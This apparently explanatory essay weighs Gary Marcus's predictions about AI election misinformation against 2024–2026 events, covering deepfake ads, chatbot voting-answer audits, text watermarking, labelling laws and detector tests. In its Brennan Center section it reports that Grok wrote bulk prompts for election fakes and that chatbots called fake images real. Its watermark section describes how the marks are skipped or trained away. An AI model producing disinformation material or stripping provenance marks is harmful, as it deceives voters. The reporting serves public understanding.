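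Some of the ads were deepfakes of opponents. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released one in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appeared to read out his own social media posts from years before. Talarico had written the posts but never recorded the video. The Express Tribune (2026) noted that the words "AI-generated" appeared in an easy-to-miss font. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) discusses another ad, in which a conservative nonprofit showed him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. People viewed the ad online millions of times.

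These ads were unlike the secret bot armies in the essay. Party committees and political groups bought the airtime, and reporters could name them. Going by the October figures, they spent an average of more than $600,000 to show each ad, not counting production. The field experiments on political advertising give little reason to expect that this money changed many votes, though most of those experiments predate ads in which an opponent seems to condemn himself.

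Marcus can fairly claim that AI has changed American elections. But the change came one election later than he suggested, and established parties caused more of it than the trolls he had in mind did.

### Wrong answers about voting

Marcus also worried in the essay that language models state falsehoods to people who want the truth. Voters put this to a practical test in 2026 when they asked chatbots how to vote, and two audits of the answers gave different results. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that answers about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting were accurate roughly 92 to 95% of the time. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports an audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14%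 of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

Differences in how audits are designed can produce a gap this large. Audits may cover different chatbots. In the nonprofit's test of seven, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, so adding or dropping one product would change the average. Auditors may also reach the models in different ways. The nonprofit ran part of its test through a developer interface, where Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, though the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. Language matters too, since Greene found accuracy consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Some models refused to answer, and an auditor who leaves refusals out will report higher accuracy than one who counts them as failures.

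An outdated answer is also different from a hallucination. A chatbot that gives last year's registration deadline is relying on an old source, and a live search can often correct it. A voter could miss the deadline in both cases, but the distinction means that neither error rate measures how often the models invented something.

Relatively few people saw these mistakes. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about voting logistics and 14% had received a bad answer, about 1% of adults would have been misinformed. That is still a few million people, enough to matter in close races if the errors kept many of them from voting. But nobody planned the errors, and there is no evidence that they consistently favoured one side.

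Leaving aside the claim about detection software, the essay's predictions compare with events up to November 2026 as follows.

| What Marcus claimed in March 2023 | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| False text is so cheap that its supply is effectively unlimited | Plausible for the cost of writing. The known operations succeeded through credible fronts, not volume, and counts of fakes would miss most machine-written text |
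| States and other bad actors will use language models for propaganda | Correct. Iranian and Russian operators did so, with little reach in 2024 and more in 2026, though OpenAI did not tie the 2026 campaigns to specific state agencies |
| The 2024 elections could be unlike any before | Not borne out by the visible evidence. AI became a large part of campaigning in 2026, mostly through openly sponsored ads |
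| Democracy may well be overwhelmed, perhaps quite soon, unless people fight back | No evidence that AI misinformation has done this. The claim has no deadline, and safeguards explain only part of the outcome |

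## What became of the remedies it proposed?

Lawmakers have gone furthest with watermarks, although Marcus expected bad actors to avoid them. The First Amendment has been an obstacle to penalties for lying at scale. The new kind of AI he wanted for detecting falsehood exists only in part, mostly as ordinary chatbots with access to other tools.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and picking one with a high score. To add a watermark, the developer uses a secret key to mark a different half of the vocabulary at each step and slightly raises the scores of the marked tokens. If "big" and "large" fit equally well and "big" is marked, the model will probably write "big". Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can work out which half was marked at each step and count how many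 of the text's tokens were marked.

In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be marked by chance. The standard deviation, which measures how much that count usually varies, is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, or about 7. A text with 140 marked words is therefore 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 50 million ordinary texts of that length.

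The signal weakens quickly in short or edited text. In a 20-word post, the same proportion would be 14 marked words, and about one in 17 ordinary posts of that length would reach that by chance. If someone rewrites half of the 200 words, the expected count falls to about 120, which about one in 350 ordinary texts would reach. At either rate, a platform checking millions of posts would wrongly flag far too many.

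Anthropic's watermark for Claude also relies on a secret pattern in word choices. According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, it survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages, where the model has few alternative wordings. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, cites Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, replying to some critics' objection that steering a model's word choices must make its writing worse. She says quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that, so text watermarks are least useful for detecting the bots that worried Marcus.

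### Labelling becomes law

The EU's AI Act now requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) points out that these included most of the chatbots and image generators people had used over the summer. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

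Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic signed the EU code and applies its marking worldwide. Uuk notes, however, that the text watermark is for future Claude models.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU rule. According to Compliance Week, it covers images, video and audio but not text, which was the essay's main concern. Large providers must also offer the public a tool for detecting their own output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports a check of 13 companies, carried out with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator. Companies don't have to make their marks readable by one another's tools, so someone with a suspicious picture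 may have to try several detectors.

### Can bad actors just use something else?

Marcus objected that a bad actor can choose a model without a watermark. He was largely right about open-weight models. People have already downloaded unmarked ones, and no law can add a watermark to those copies. The method above works while the model is choosing words, so someone running the model on their own computer can leave that step out. Developers can instead train the preference for marked words into the model's parameters, but further training gradually removes it. *OpenMarkX* (2025) presents a method designed to resist this. With the detector set to flag 5% of unmarked texts by mistake, the method caught 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of further training, but only 37% after 1,500, when the best competing method caught 23%. Users may also weaken a watermark unintentionally through ordinary changes,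 such as compressing a model to save memory, and *OpenStamp* (2026) tests the effects of these changes.

Yet propagandists don't always choose the safest tool. The Iranian and Russian operators whom OpenAI caught in 2026 were using ChatGPT, although unmarked models were available for free. So some propagandists would have produced marked text, though these cases don't show what most of them do.

An editor who received one of the Iranian campaign's articles might have learned from the watermark that AI had helped write it, but not that the journalist was invented. Honest freelancers use AI too, so a watermark becomes weaker evidence of lying as more people write with AI. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, notes that Claude's marks can appear on human writing it has only edited.

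### Penalties and the First Amendment

In his December 2022 newsletter essay, Marcus had suggested treating misinformation like libel, letting people sue if its makers acted with enough malice and produced enough of it. Unlike libel, though, a lie about voting machines or immigration often has no identifiable victim.

The First Amendment protects many such lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. The government can punish some harmful falsehoods, such as fraud, defamation and perjury, but the court refused to treat falsehood in general as unprotected. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must usually serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Marcus's emphasis on scale doesn't solve this, because protected speech doesn't lose its protection when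 someone repeats it a million times. There is also good reason for these limits, since officials with the power to punish political falsehoods could use it against their opponents.

More than half the states have nevertheless passed laws on election deepfakes. Some ban deceptive ones close to a vote, while others require labels. California did both in 2024, and also required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls sued, having made a parody advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. A federal judge blocked the ban that October, noting that the label it required on parodies would have filled Kohls's entire screen. In August 2025 the judge struck down the ban under the First Amendment, and the platform rules because they conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. X challenged Minnesota's criminal ban the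 same year.

Rules that only require sponsors to label AI in paid campaign ads have better prospects in court, because the Supreme Court has long accepted disclosure requirements for political advertising. Congress has not passed any law specifically on AI in elections. Shortly before California's law took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported that neither chamber had considered any legislation on AI-generated images, except in relation to sexual abuse.

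### The fake Biden call

The best-known election deepfake of 2024 tested existing law. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November, though they could vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the call.

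The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under a rule against disguising a caller's number with intent to defraud or cause harm, because the calls appeared to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The phone company that carried the calls paid another $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges.

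This partly supports Marcus, since regulators imposed a large penalty on someone who had deceived voters on a large scale. But they penalised Kramer for using a false phone number, and the rule would not have applied if he had posted the recording on social media. The criminal case failed even though he admitted being behind the call.

Foreign troll farms are even harder to punish. The United States indicted 13 Russians in 2018 over the 2016 influence campaign, but never got any of them into court.

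### Detecting AI is different from detecting lies

A new kind of AI that detects falsehood might determine whether a machine made something or judge whether it is true. These are different jobs because people write lies without AI, AI writes plenty of accurate text, and a genuine photograph can carry a false caption.

Marcus was right that detectors of machine-written text were poor in March 2023. OpenAI had released one that January that caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and it withdrew the tool in July. Detectors have since improved. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several in 2025 and found that the best commercial one made almost no errors on longer passages. Short posts are still harder to classify, for much the same reason that they are harder to watermark.

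Image detectors can do harm by casting doubt on real pictures. A politician could, for example, cite a false alarm to dismiss a genuine photograph. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five detectors and found that overall they labeled 13% of authentic images AI-generated, while one detector mislabeled 40%. If a newsroom checked 1,000 real photographs and 10 fakes, the overall rate would produce about 130 false alarms. Even if the tools caught every fake, 93% of their warnings would be wrong.

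### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots on both tasks between February and August 2026. Its researchers drew on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results, then put false claims about rigged machines, mass voter fraud and non-citizen voting to six chatbots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed.

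The models were less reliable on details. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports, from an interview with study co-author Lawrence Norden, that half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden said many of the broken links led to real government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

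The results were much worse for images, video and audio. Every AI tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible and an image of an invented raid on people registering voters. They also asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for making such material in bulk. Most refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote them. When the researchers showed chatbots the fakes and asked whether they were real, most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. Some described the events as real and credited the pictures to photographers.

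The researchers repeated some of these tests after California's law took effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots were not looking for the labels the law requires. The exception was Gemini, which read the metadata (the information stored in an image file), identified more fakes and hedged its answers more. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, retested six image generators and found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had switched to cartoons for election fraud prompts. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

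Marcus had argued that language models were poor at fighting misinformation because they had no way to check the truth. That now looks too pessimistic about familiar claims. Journalists and officials have written about election conspiracy theories for years, so a model has plenty of reliable text to draw on. New claims are harder, because someone has to check them before a chatbot can pass on the correction. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing its corrections. Grok and one Gemini model used the corrections to give the right answer about AI-made images of Earth, but two other Gemini models kept getting it wrong.

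His view holds up better for pictures, where a chatbot judging by appearance has no such record to consult. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found in *AI Fools Itself* that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora in 78 to 95% of prompts when the videos had no watermark. Gemini did better in the Brennan Center's test because it could check for a label as well as the image's appearance. This resembles Marcus's December 2022 proposal to combine language models with databases and reasoning tools. It also makes his third remedy depend on his first, because Gemini can find a label only if the image's maker added one and nobody removed it.

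### The larger programme

Marcus made much broader proposals when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked for a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before companies released AI systems widely. He also wanted an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them, and an international body for AI safety research.

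Marcus argued in his December 2023 interview with Beres that Congress could not pass a new law for each new model, so a national agency should have the power to adjust the rules. Scientists should decide which models were dangerous enough to need the strictest rules, he said, and independent scientists should examine systems in something like peer review. He thought AI deserved a Cabinet-level office but doubted that Washington was willing to create one. He also wanted a global agency, inside or outside the UN, to help countries share information and keep databases of incidents. He said President Biden's executive order on AI, then six weeks old, "doesn't really have teeth".

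President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress has not created the agency Marcus wanted or required approval before release. California moved closer to his idea of outside scrutiny in 2026, when it adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Auditors can examine a company's work, but Marcus also wanted a regulator who could stop a release.
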